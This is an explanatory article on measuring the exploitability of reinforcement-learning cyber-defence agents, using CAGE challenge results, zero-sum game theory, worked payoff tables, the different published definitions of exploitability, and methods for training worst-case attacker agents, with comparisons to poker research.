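# Exploitability of cyber-defence agents: measuring how far learned attackers push a defender below the game value

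## Attackers, defenders and the value of a game

Exploitability is a measure from game theory of how much worse a player with a fixed strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it than optimal play would have guaranteed. Researchers have started to apply it to autonomous cyber-defence agents, which are programs that monitor a computer network and choose how to respond to an intruder. They use the same responses as a human security team, such as isolating a machine, killing a process or restoring a disk from a clean backup. All of these disrupt the network to some degree. Wiping a machine, for example, takes it out of service whether or not anyone had broken into it.

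Companies already automate part of this work with playbooks, which are fixed rules triggered by known attack signatures. Newer agents learn their rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays through a very large number of simulated intrusions, receives a numerical reward at each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. Nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks, and it depends heavily on how those simulators calculate scores.

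### Ranking defenders against attackers they already know

The best-known scoreboards are the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions. The series began in August 2021, according to *CAGE Challenge 4*, the public notes to the fourth round from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership between five countries. Entrants submit a defender, called Blue, and the organisers run it in a simulator against an attacker, called Red.

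*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second round, CAGE 2, which had a small factory network and three scripted attackers. B-line is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the server that runs the factory. Meander starts without the layout and works through the network one part at a time, trying to take every machine in each part before moving on. Sleep does nothing, and is included to expose defenders that respond to intrusions that aren't there. The organisers ran each defender against each attacker for 1,000 episodes at each of three episode lengths, and a higher average reward meant a better defender.

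Entrants could train on the same attackers, and the strongest class of entries took full advantage of this by combining several separately trained policies with a selector. The selector identified the attacker from the first signs of activity on the network, then switched to the policy trained against it. This is a sound way to win the competition, but it relies on the defender facing only the attackers on the list.

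Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, object to ranking defenders on the attackers used in training. They argue that this rewards a defender for fitting itself to known opponents, while real opponents change their methods. A deployed defender often cannot adapt because its operators will usually freeze it before release, so any weakness left after training remains for an intruder to find.

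An easy way to check how much this matters in practice is to train a defender on one scripted attacker and test it on another, and the results are fairly mild. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse, even against Meander, than one trained on both Meander and B-line, so specialising did not always help. But both attackers are hand-written scripts, and neither was designed to find the tested defender's weaknesses. Rice and colleagues kept the actions of the standard CAGE 4 attacker but changed by hand how often it used each one and which machine it targeted next. The losses of two leading defenders grew about sixfold.

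That sixfold loss is alarming but hard to interpret. The altered attacker may exploit a weakness in these two defenders, or it may simply be stronger and do more damage against any defender. Telling the two apart requires a benchmark for how well a defender could possibly do, which a longer list of scripted attackers will not provide. Defenders are still usually tested against such lists. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) tests its defenders on hand-designed variants of B-line and Meander, and *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) uses only the attackers that came with CAGE 2 because, it notes, designing a new one is difficult.

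### A network as a game with hidden information

Game theory provides the benchmark once researchers model network defence as a game. Palmer and colleagues use a partially observable Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the players' current actions, and "partially observable" means that neither player sees the whole situation.

The *state* is the full condition of the network at one moment, including which machines the intruder has broken into, how much control it has over each, and which decoys are running. An *observation* is the part of the state that a player sees. In CAGE 2 the defender can check the network broadly or examine one machine closely, but an intruder may not show up in either. The attacker also sees only part of the state, since it learns about machines by scanning them and may unknowingly attack a decoy.

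At each step both players choose an *action*. The CAGE 2 defender has 145, counting each combination of a move and a target. The defender's Remove action throws an intruder off a machine only if the intruder has not yet gained root access, meaning full control. Restore works even then, but it carries a penalty. As in a real intrusion, the attacker finds machines, finds the services they run, exploits one, escalates to root, and finally disrupts the factory's operations.

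After each step the defender receives a *reward*, which in CAGE 2 is always zero or negative:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts under root control − 1) − (servers under root control) − (1 if the defender used Restore) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server)

The "− 1" is there because the attacker starts every episode with root on one user machine, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine. If the attacker has root on three hosts and one server, and the defender runs Restore, the reward for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the server is the operational one and the attacker also disrupts it, the reward is −12.2.

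An *episode* is one complete run, which lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps in CAGE 2. The defender's score is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Scores cannot exceed zero, so they measure losses, and −30 is much better than −100.

### Policies, mixtures and best responses

A *policy* is a complete rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. A simple defender policy is "Restore any user machine that raises an alert, and otherwise set up a decoy." A large neural network can also be a policy, and B-line and Meander are attacker policies. Because exploits sometimes fail and alerts sometimes go missing, the same two policies can produce different total rewards across episodes. The *payoff*, written *u*(*d*, *a*), is the defender's expected total reward over an episode when defender policy *d* meets attacker policy *a*.

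A *mixture* is a set of policies with probabilities attached. The player draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. A defender might, for instance, run a policy that concentrates on the user machines in two episodes out of three, and one that concentrates on the servers in the third. The selector in the CAGE 2 entries is something else. It chooses on the evidence of what it has seen, with no draw beforehand, so the selector and its specialists together make up one large policy. When the defender uses mixture *x* and the attacker mixture *y*, the payoff is the average over all the pairings the draws can produce:

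*u*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *x*(*d*) *y*(*a*) *u*(*d*, *a*), summed over every defender policy *d* and attacker policy *a*

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent, whether that opponent plays one policy or a mixture. The specialists inside the CAGE 2 entries were attempts at best responses, one to B-line and another to Meander. An attacker's best response to a defender that never checks the user machines is probably to gain a lasting foothold on them and launch every attack from there. The search for a best response can leave out mixtures, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of its members' payoffs and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

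### One number for the whole game

The remaining assumption is that the game is *zero-sum*, meaning the attacker receives exactly the negative of the defender's payoff. Palmer and colleagues build this in by training their attackers on the defender's reward with the sign reversed. This doesn't describe real criminals accurately, since an intruder may want customer records or a ransom and gains nothing when the defender loses a point by restoring a laptop. But the assumption is cautious for the defender, because a minimum payoff guaranteed against an attacker who wants only to lower the defender's payoff is also guaranteed against any attacker with other aims and the same moves.

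Suppose an intruder can reach the operational network through a web server or a file server, and the defender can watch only one of them closely in each episode. The table gives the defender's payoff, using invented numbers.

| | Attack through the web server | Attack through the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the web server | −10 | −40 |
| Watch the file server | −70 | −10 |

A defender that always watches the web server will lose 40 once the attacker notices, and one that always watches the file server will lose 70, so −40 is the best result the defender can guarantee with a single policy. Similarly, if the attacker always takes one route, the defender can watch that route and lose only 10. Where the result falls between −40 and −10 depends on which side predicts the other's choice.

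Suppose the defender randomises, watching the web server with probability 2/3 and the file server with probability 1/3. Its expected payoff is 2/3 × (−10) + 1/3 × (−70) = −30 if the attacker chooses the web server, and 2/3 × (−40) + 1/3 × (−10) = −30 if the attacker chooses the file server. The attacker therefore can't expect to gain more than 30. It can guarantee an expected gain of 30 by attacking the web server with probability 1/3 and the file server with probability 2/3, because the defender's expected payoff is then −30 whichever server it watches.

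That the two figures meet is no accident of the numbers. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies, a result known as the minimax theorem:

*v* = max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

In the first expression, the defender commits to a mixture, anticipating that the attacker will study it and pick the most damaging reply. In the second, the attacker commits first and the defender replies. Going second was worth 30 points in the example with single policies, but it gives no advantage when both sides can use mixtures. The common number *v* is the *game value*, which is the payoff the defender can guarantee with optimal play and also the lowest payoff to which an optimal attacker can hold the defender.

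The guarantee applies only to the defender's long-run average, which no attacker can push below −30. The defender in the example will still lose 70 in some episodes. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker may know the defender's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. An intruder who could tell at the start which server the defender was watching could again choose the better square of the table every time.

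A defender needs to randomise unless one policy does best against every attacker. Such a policy is unlikely to exist in network defence, because each side acts without seeing most of what the other is doing, and a predictable player loses the advantage of having its actions hidden. In CAGE 2, Palmer and colleagues found that a policy taken from their final defending mixture and used alone could lose about 99 points to one of their attackers, compared with roughly 30 for the whole mixture.

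The example also shows the problem with a scripted benchmark. Suppose its only attacker always enters through the web server. A defender that always watches the web server scores −10 and the optimal mixture scores −30, so the more exploitable defender is 20 points ahead on the leaderboard. No defender can beat the game value against an optimal attacker, so a score of −10 in a game whose value is −30 mainly reflects the attacker's poor play.

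### Equilibrium and near-equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixtures, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only its own mixture. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the defender the game value, so some papers call the game value the Nash value. In the example, the defender's equilibrium mixture is 2/3 and 1/3, and the attacker's is 1/3 and 2/3.

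Every policy in an equilibrium mixture is a best response to the opponent's mixture, which can mislead anyone choosing what to deploy. Always watching the web server scores −30 against the attacker's equilibrium mixture, the same as the defender's full mixture, and is simpler to install. But it keeps that score only while the attacker doesn't react. Palmer and colleagues compare the choice to making the same throw every time in rock, paper, scissors.

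Exact equilibria are out of reach for realistic networks. A CAGE 2 defender has 145 actions available at every step, so even the shortest episode allows more than 10^64 action sequences, too many to list in a payoff table, and the defender's choices can also depend on what it observes. Researchers aim instead for an *epsilon-equilibrium*, a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by switching alone. Suppose the defender in the example watches the web server with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3, while the attacker keeps to its equilibrium mixture. The payoff is still −30. The attacker could push it to −31 by always using the file server, and the defender cannot gain from any change, so the pair is an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to 1. Epsilon is measured in units of reward, and whether 1 is small depends on the game. In CAGE 2, it equals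 the penalty for one Restore, or a tenth of the penalty for one successful disruption.

Both definitions describe a pair of players, but someone deciding whether to install a defender has only the defender, and an intruder need not play the equilibrium strategy. That person needs to know how far this defender's payoff falls below what optimal play would guarantee when it faces the worst attacker for it.

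## Exploitability as a gap below the game value

The exploitability of a defender mixture *x* is the game value minus the defender's payoff against the attacker that hurts *x* most:

exploitability(*x*) = *v* − min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*)

The minimum covers every attacker policy in the game, though the search can leave out mixtures of policies, as in any search for a best response. Exploitability is measured in units of reward. If a CAGE 2 defender has an exploitability of 10, the strongest attacker against it can push its average reward per episode 10 points below what optimal play guarantees. Ten points is the penalty for one disruption of the operational server. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a study of programs that play poker, chess and Go, defines the same gap for either player of a zero-sum game.

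### A worked example

In an invented game, the defender chooses between policies D1 and D2, and the attacker chooses between A1 and A2. D1 scores −10 against A1 and −40 against A2. D2 scores −50 against A1 and −20 against A2.

If the defender plays D1 with probability *p*, its expected payoff is −50 + 40*p* against A1 and −20 − 20*p* against A2. Both payoffs equal −30 when *p* is one half. A higher *p* lowers the payoff against A2 and a lower *p* lowers the payoff against A1, so the game value is −30 and only the half-and-half mixture guarantees it.

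| Defender | Payoff against A1 | Payoff against A2 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D1 | −10 | −40 | 10 |
| D1 80% of the time, D2 20% | −18 | −36 | 6 |
| D1 and D2 half the time each | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Always D2 | −50 | −20 | 20 |

The 80/20 defender does worst against A2, scoring −36, so its exploitability is −30 − (−36) = 6. In this game, playing D1 too rarely is twice as exploitable as playing it too often by the same amount. Exploitability is 2 for a defender that plays D1 60% of the time and 4 for one that plays it 40% of the time.

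The gap can never be negative. The game value is the highest worst-case payoff that any defender mixture achieves, so the worst-case payoff of one particular mixture cannot exceed it:

*v* = max over *x*′ of min over *a* of *u*(*x*′, *a*) ≥ min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*)

The two sides are equal only when *x* achieves the highest worst case, which is the definition of optimal. So exploitability is zero for an optimal mixture and positive for every other. This holds only if the tester finds the true minimum. A tester who ran the pure D1 defender only against A1 would calculate −30 − (−10) = −20. Exploitability cannot be negative, so this result would show that the search had missed a worse attacker.

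Subtracting the game value doesn't change how two defenders rank, because both face the same *v*. It separates the loss a better defender would have avoided from the loss inherent in the game. The 80/20 defender can lose 36 points, but no defender could guarantee losing fewer than 30.

In some games, nearly all of the loss is unavoidable. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated the values of five board and dice games with hidden information. One is a three-by-three version of Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Its value to the first player is 1, meaning that a first player who plays optimally always wins, so a second player who loses every game has an exploitability of zero.

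That result is correct, but it shows how coarse the measure can be. A second player who resists cleverly gets the same zero as one who plays at random. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one ingenious line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Network-defence rewards accumulate over many steps, so they usually distinguish between defenders more finely than a win or a loss does. But exploitability still doesn't reflect how hard it is to find the most damaging attacker.

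The table also shows why a mixture's exploitability can't be measured by testing its policies separately. The exploitabilities of D1 and D2 are 10 and 20, so their 80/20 average is 12, but the 80/20 mixture has an exploitability of only 6. For the half-and-half mixture, the average is 15 and the actual exploitability is zero. The mixtures are less exploitable because an attacker must commit before it knows which policy the defender has drawn, and the most damaging attack against D1 is not the most damaging against D2. The weighted average is therefore an upper bound on the mixture's exploitability, and may be far above it.

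### Why the optimal attacker is a poor test

Testing a defender against the strongest attacker in the game, the one that plays its equilibrium mixture, can fail to reveal the defender's exploitability. In the example, that attacker uses A1 one third of the time and A2 two thirds of the time. Both defender policies then get the game value, as in the earlier example with two servers: 1/3 × (−10) + 2/3 × (−40) = −30 for D1, and 1/3 × (−50) + 2/3 × (−20) = −30 for D2. Every mixture of the two also gets −30. The defender that always plays D2 therefore gets the same score as the optimal defender, even though it has the largest exploitability in the table.

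The reason is that an equilibrium attacker protects itself against every possible defence. To take 50 points from the D2 defender, an attacker has to use A1 every time, but it would then gain only 10 if the defender switched to D1. The equilibrium attacker avoids that risk and so gives up the chance to exploit a particular mistake.

The test does catch some mistakes. Suppose the defender had a third policy, D3, which got −60 against A1 and −30 against A2. It would average −40 against the equilibrium attacker, 10 points below the game value. D3 is worse than D2 against both attacks, so no optimal defender would use it. But the equilibrium attacker cannot detect a defender that uses sensible policies in the wrong proportions. An extreme case is a defender that always plays one frozen policy from an optimal mixture. Detecting this kind of mistake requires an attacker chosen to exploit that particular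 defender.

### What each player gains by switching

Nobody knows the exact game value for a realistic network, so researchers often measure something that doesn't require it. They start from a pair of mixtures, *x* for the defender and *y* for the attacker, and ask how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. This is the player's *deviation gain*, which Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, call regret:

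attacker's deviation gain = *u*(*x*, *y*) − min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*)

defender's deviation gain = max over *d* of *u*(*d*, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose the 80/20 defender faces an attacker that uses A1 and A2 half the time each. The payoff is −27, halfway between −18 and −36. By switching to A2 every time, the attacker could push the defender down to −36, so the attacker's deviation gain is 9. Against this attacker, the defender would get −25 by always playing D1 and −35 by always playing D2, so its best option is D1 and its deviation gain is 2.

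Neither number is an exploitability. The defender's exploitability is still 6. The attacker is exploitable too, because its mixture isn't optimal either. An optimal attacker would hold the defender to −30, but a well-chosen defender can reach −25 against this one, so the attacker's exploitability is 5.

The deviation gains differ from the exploitabilities because they start from the current payoff of −27, which is 3 points above the game value. Adding and subtracting *v* in the two definitions makes the relationship exact:

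attacker's deviation gain = defender's exploitability + (*u*(*x*, *y*) − *v*)

defender's deviation gain = attacker's exploitability − (*u*(*x*, *y*) − *v*)

In the example, these become 9 = 6 + 3 and 2 = 5 − 3. A deviation gain therefore equals the opponent's exploitability if and only if the current payoff equals the game value. If the current payoff is above the value, the attacker has been playing suboptimally, and its deviation gain comes from correcting its own mistakes as well as exploiting the defender's.

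The term in brackets disappears when the two lines are added. The sum is the *combined gap*, also called NashConv:

combined gap = max over *d* of *u*(*d*, *y*) − min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*)

Here it is −25 − (−36) = 11, which matches both 9 + 2 and 6 + 5. The formula uses neither the game value nor the current payoff, so two best responses are enough to calculate the result. Timbers and colleagues give the same derivation, but their printed formula is missing a minus sign and would give −11 here.

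The combined gap is the sum of the defender's and the attacker's exploitabilities, neither of which can be negative. It is therefore zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium, and it is an upper bound on the defender's exploitability. If the combined gap is 11, the defender falls at most 11 points below the game value, but the gap alone doesn't show how much of the 11 comes from the defender. A poor attacker mixture can make the gap large even when the defender is good. For example, an optimal defender paired with an attacker that always uses A1 has a combined gap of 20, all of it from the attacker's exploitability.

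Although the equilibrium attacker is a poor opponent for testing the 80/20 defender, it is a good starting point for measuring deviation gain. With this attacker, the current payoff is exactly −30, and the attacker gains 6 by switching to A2, which is the defender's true exploitability.

### One name for several quantities

Published papers use "exploitability" for at least four different calculations, so readers comparing numbers across papers have to check which calculation each paper uses.

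Palmer and colleagues define the defender's exploitability as a deviation gain, which is the attacker's payoff with a newly trained response minus its payoff with its current policy. They add that if the difference is zero or less, the defender can't be exploited. That holds when the current payoff equals the game value, but not in general. Suppose the 80/20 defender already faces an attacker that always uses A2. The attacker is already exploiting the defender as fully as possible, so its deviation gain is zero, even though the defender gets −36 and the game value is −30.

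Palmer and colleagues' stopping rule for training avoids this problem because it adds the gains of both players. In the case just described, the defender could raise its payoff from −36 to −20 by switching to D2, so the combined gap is 16 and training would continue. Their formula adds the payoffs of the two responses, each from its own player's point of view. It doesn't need to subtract the players' current payoffs, because these cancel in a zero-sum game. For the 80/20 defender and the 50/50 attacker, the defender's response earns −25 and the attacker's earns 36, for a total of 11.

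Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) also measure the sum in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They call it NashConv and note that it is called exploitability when there are two players. Martin and Sandholm treat the two terms as synonyms and mention that the quantity is also called the duality gap in two-player zero-sum games.

Rudolph and colleagues divide the sum by two, and Timbers and colleagues divide it by the number of players, which is also two here. In a board game, half the sum is what a perfectly prepared opponent would win per game if it played each side half the time. Against the example pair, such an opponent would earn 36 as the attacker and −25 as the defender, an average of 5.5. This interpretation fits network defence poorly, because a company that installs a defender will never use it to attack and has no direct interest in the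 weaknesses of the attacker that the defender trained against.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces regret-weighted payoff sampling, a method for deciding which pairs of policies are worth simulating. The paper uses the larger of the two deviation gains instead of their sum. The larger gain is exactly the smallest epsilon for which the pair is an epsilon-equilibrium. The pair in the example is an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to 9, even though its combined gap is 11. A rule that requires a combined gap below 10 would therefore reject a pair that already meets the definition for an epsilon of 10, which makes the rule somewhat stricter than necessary.

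The table gives each quantity for the same 80/20 defender, paired with three different attackers.

| Quantity | Attacker uses A1 half the time | Attacker always uses A2 | Attacker plays its equilibrium mixture | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's gap below the game value | 6 | 6 | 6 | Timbers and colleagues, as δ |
| Attacker's deviation gain | 9 | 0 | 6 | Palmer and colleagues, for one player |
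| Larger of the two deviation gains | 9 | 16 | 6 | Lanier and colleagues |
| Sum of the two deviation gains | 11 | 16 | 6 | Lanctot and colleagues; Martin and Sandholm |
| Half the sum | 5.5 | 8 | 3 | Timbers and colleagues; Rudolph and colleagues |

The gap below the game value (top row) is the only measure that depends on the defender alone. The others also depend on the attacker. They are useful for checking whether training has reached an equilibrium, which is the question in most of these papers. They are harder to use for choosing between two defenders, particularly when each comes paired with its own attacker.

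Mixing up the two kinds of quantity can cause errors even within one paper. Timbers and colleagues describe a pair as an epsilon-equilibrium if neither player's gap to the game value exceeds epsilon. The 80/20 defender and the 50/50 attacker have gaps of 6 and 5, so epsilon would be 6 by that test, but the attacker can gain 9 by switching. A player's deviation gain can be as large as the two gaps combined, so the gaps guarantee an equilibrium only to within twice the larger one.

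The game that Lanier and colleagues study also differs in being general-sum, meaning that the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs to the defender. Without a single game value to measure a gap from, they must use deviation gains. They also rescale all payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so the result is a fraction of the payoff range. In the example, where payoffs run from −50 to −10, a gain of 9 would become 0.225.

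Outside zero-sum games, a small deviation gain also gives the defender a weaker guarantee. Lanier and colleagues write that no attacker can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than the equilibrium's exploitability, but this limits only the attacker's gain, not the defender's loss. For example, an intruder might earn the same from quietly copying a customer database as from copying it and then wiping the server. Switching to wiping the server gains the intruder nothing, so the deviation gain is zero, but it could harm the defender badly.

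### Average scores and head-to-head results

A leaderboard score is the defender's payoff against an attacker mixture chosen by the organisers. If they run each attacker for the same number of episodes and average the results, the mixture weights all attackers equally. That mixture need not be the worst one for any entrant.

Adding more attackers to the list doesn't solve this as long as the organisers keep averaging. In the example, a test with both A1 and A2 would include every attacker policy. With equal weights, the defender that always plays D1 would score −25, the 80/20 defender −27, the optimal defender −30 and the one that always plays D2 −35, so the optimal defender would come third out of four. Reporting each defender's lowest score instead of its average would rank all four correctly, but only because this list contains the worst attack for each of them.

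Head-to-head results, which researchers often use to rank board-game programs, have a related weakness. Rudolph and colleagues consider them unsatisfactory for games with hidden information because they can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Two network defenders can't play each other, so the nearest equivalent is to run each against the other team's attackers, but the ranking then depends on which teams took part.

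Even a match against a strong opponent may not reveal how exploitable a player is. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train a player for Leduc poker, a research game with a six-card deck. It lost by a clear but moderate 0.72 points per game to a player produced by CFR+, an algorithm that converges on equilibrium play. Yet the A2C player had a NashConv of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that moves at random.

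The two scales are not directly comparable, because NashConv adds up a perfect opponent's winnings from both seats. Halving it gives 2.39 points per game, still more than three times what the CFR+ player won. In Liar's Dice, the other game tested, the two results are much closer after the same halving. The CFR+ player won 0.655 per game, and a perfect opponent would have won 0.79. A near-equilibrium opponent may therefore fail to exploit most of a player's weakness or very little of it, and we can't tell which from the head-to-head result alone.

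Lanctot and colleagues found that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of training methods. They compared their own methods with an older one, neural fictitious self-play, on a harder version of Leduc poker. The older method eventually reached a lower exploitability in the two-player game, but their own methods won more against a fixed set of opponents, which included a random player and two players derived from an equilibrium-finding algorithm. They suggest that their policies had learned to detect and exploit the flaws of weaker opponents, and were somewhat further from equilibrium as a result.

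In the two-by-two game, someone who was sure that intruders would always use A1 would likewise be right to prefer D1 to the optimal mixture. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, players with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, so minimising exploitability and beating the likely opponents are often compatible aims. They conflict when the likely opponents are weak in predictable ways, as scripted attackers are.

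In CAGE 2, Palmer and colleagues trained an attacker against an openly available defender and reduced that defender's payoff to −117.82. They estimate the game value at about −30, which would put the defender's exploitability at 88 points or more. Against their final defending mixture, the same attacker only reduced the payoff to −21.96, which is better for the defender than the estimated game value. An attacker that does severe damage to one defender may therefore do very little to another, so measuring exploitability requires searching for a new attacker for each defender.

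## Training an attacker to approximate the worst case

A program can calculate the most damaging attacker exactly in a small game but not in a network simulator, so researchers train an attacker and hope it comes close.

### Where exact calculation works

The exact calculation fixes the defender's policy and works backwards from the end of the game. A set of situations that a player can't tell apart is called an *information state*. At each of the attacker's information states, the program weights every situation by the probability that chance and the defender's policy would lead there, picks the action with the best weighted average, and carries that average back to the previous decision.

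Kuhn poker, a teaching game with three cards, has only 12 information states, but the method also works on much larger games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that finds exact best responses in 11 to 47 seconds in their five board and dice games, the largest of which has 27 million information states. OpenSpiel, the standard research library, ran out of memory on all five games, using a machine with 256 gigabytes.

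Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points. An exact best response can still be computed, partly because each player hides only two cards and every bet is public. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta introduced Cepheus, a program that plays this game almost perfectly. The best possible opponent would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand from it (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). That is about one big blind per thousand hands, too little for an opponent to distinguish from luck in a lifetime of play. Because the best response is exact, no opponent could win more than this on average.

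Larger games are too large to compute the worst case exactly. Timbers and colleagues estimate that no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, has around 10^160 decision points and Go has about 10^170.

Besides their size, network simulators are difficult because much more is hidden from the attacker than in poker. To weight the possibilities correctly, a program would have to track every combination of network condition and defender memory that fits what the attacker has seen. Simulators also generally produce one random outcome at a time, without listing all possible outcomes and their probabilities. Palmer and colleagues accept that exact best responses are often intractable and aim for assurance against a "resource bounded" worst-case opponent, meaning the worst one that limited computing can find.

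### Training the substitute

A learned attacker replaces the exact calculation with trial and error. A careful measurement has six steps:

1. Freeze every policy in the defender's mixture, and the probabilities with which the defender uses them.
2. At the start of each training episode, draw one defender policy with those probabilities, without revealing the draw to the attacker.
3. Let the attacker play the episode for the defender's reward with the sign reversed, update its policy by reinforcement learning, and continue for many episodes.
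4. Repeat the whole training run with different random seeds and different learning algorithms.
5. Keep the attacker that does the most damage.
6. Score that attacker on fresh episodes that played no part in training or selection.

The CAGE simulators support training an attacker in principle, but Palmer and colleagues note that researchers must modify them before one learned agent can train against another.

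Freezing the defender turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem. While both sides are learning, an attack that worked an hour ago may fail now because the defender has changed, so the attacker is chasing a moving target. A frozen defender is just another part of the environment, like an unreliable network connection. Suppose *s* is the full situation, including the defender's memory, *a* is the attacker's action and *b* is the defender's. The probability of moving to situation *s*′ is then

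P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*), summed over every defender action *b*

where π(*b* | *s*) is the probability that the frozen policy chooses *b*. Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the optimal solution to that problem is exactly a best response to the defender.

The attacker doesn't see *s* or which policy was drawn from the mixture in step 2. Suppose a mixture uses a cautious policy in 80% of episodes and an aggressive one in 20%. The cautious policy restores a machine in the first five steps 10% of the time, and the aggressive one does so 60% of the time. An attacker that loses a machine this early should raise its estimate that it faces the aggressive policy from 20% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 60%, and may do better by changing its plan. Without some form of memory,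 such as a recurrent neural network or a record of recent observations, it can't adapt during the episode and may do less damage than a better attacker would.

Revealing the draw to the attacker would cause the opposite error, overestimating exploitability. In the two-by-two game from the previous section, an attacker that knew which policy it faced would always use A2 against D1 and A1 against D2. This would reduce the 80/20 defender's expected payoff to 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−50) = −42, so the measured exploitability would be 12. The true figure is 6, because an attacker in the actual game doesn't know which policy was drawn.

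The best score in a first test is probably partly luck, so step 6 removes this selection effect by testing again on fresh episodes. Suppose twenty trained attackers all hold the defender to a true average of −33, but each test score has random error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the twenty scores will be about −36.7 on average, which is worse for the defender than any attacker in this game can achieve. Rudolph and colleagues took the same precaution when comparing training methods, choosing the five best settings from a first round of runs and then rerunning each with ten new seeds.

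### A lower bound, and what zero means

Training produces some attacker policy *â*. Exploitability is defined by the minimum over all attacker policies, and *â* is one of them, so the defender's payoff against *â* can't be below that minimum:

*u*(*x*, *â*) ≥ min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*)

Subtracting both sides from the game value reverses the inequality:

*v* − *u*(*x*, *â*) ≤ *v* − min over *a* of *u*(*x*, *a*) = exploitability(*x*)

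When the game value is known, a learned attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability. The bound equals the true exploitability only if the attacker is an exact best response to the defender.

The most damaging attacker against the 80/20 defender always uses A2. A poorly trained attacker might still use A1 some of the time, and measuring with it would understate the defender's exploitability.

| How often the learned attacker uses A1 | Defender's payoff | Exploitability reading | Amount missed |
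|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −36 | 6 | 0 |
| 1/6 of the time | −33 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 of the time | −30 | 0 | 6 |
| 4/9 of the time | −28 | −2 | 8 |
| Always | −18 | −12 | 18 |

The defender is the same in every row, so the readings differ only because some searches are better than others. The attacker that reaches −33 finds half of the weakness. The one that reaches −28 gives a reading of −2, which can't be the true exploitability. That search did worse than an attacker playing its equilibrium mixture, which would have held this defender to −30 without knowing anything about it.

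A reading of exactly zero is less conclusive. An optimal defender has an exploitability of zero, but a suboptimal one can also give that reading. The equilibrium attacker in the third row, for example, gives zero against every mixture of D1 and D2. Few people would expect a neural network trained in a complex simulator to be exactly optimal, so a zero probably means that the search missed a stronger attack.

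The same reasoning applies to deviation gains. An attacker can always keep its current mixture, so its exact gain from switching is never negative. A negative result means that the newly trained attacker is weaker than the one it was supposed to improve on. Palmer and colleagues' rule that a gain of zero or less means no exploit exists therefore fails for learned responses too. One of the gains they report for CAGE 2 is −12.50.

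An easy partial remedy is to keep every earlier attacker as a candidate, including scripted ones, and report the most damaging. Each candidate gives a valid lower bound, so the largest is valid too. If the attacker's current mixture is among the candidates, the reported gain can't fall below zero, though it may still be far below the true gain.

Lower bounds also can't rank defenders. A defender with a lower bound of 3 may be more exploitable than one with a lower bound of 5, because the search may have missed more of the first defender's weakness. Similarly, when both responses are learned, a combined gap below epsilon doesn't prove that a pair of mixtures is an epsilon-equilibrium, because the true gap may be larger.

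### What early searches found in poker

Poker researchers faced this problem well before anyone trained attackers for network defence. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced *local best response*, a shortcut for games too large to solve. At each decision, it uses the frozen player's known policy to work out which cards that player probably holds, then looks a short way ahead. It estimates the outcome with a simple rule, such as assuming that both players will check or call until the end, rather than searching the rest of the hand.

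The method is fast, but the results depend heavily on its settings. Timbers and colleagues cite a case in no-limit poker where changing the permitted bet sizes changed the result against one fixed policy from −867 to 46 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The policy would have looked comfortably safe if only the first setting had been tested.

Their own method, ISMCTS-BR, replaces the simple rule with a neural network and searches much further ahead. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, each starting with a sample of the hidden cards drawn with the correct probabilities given what the frozen player has done so far. On the attacker's turns, the search favours moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. On the frozen player's turns, it takes a move from that player's policy, so the simulations include the player's habitual mistakes. When a simulation reaches a new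 position, the network estimates how the game will end. The network then trains on the results to predict final outcomes and favour the moves that the search explored most.

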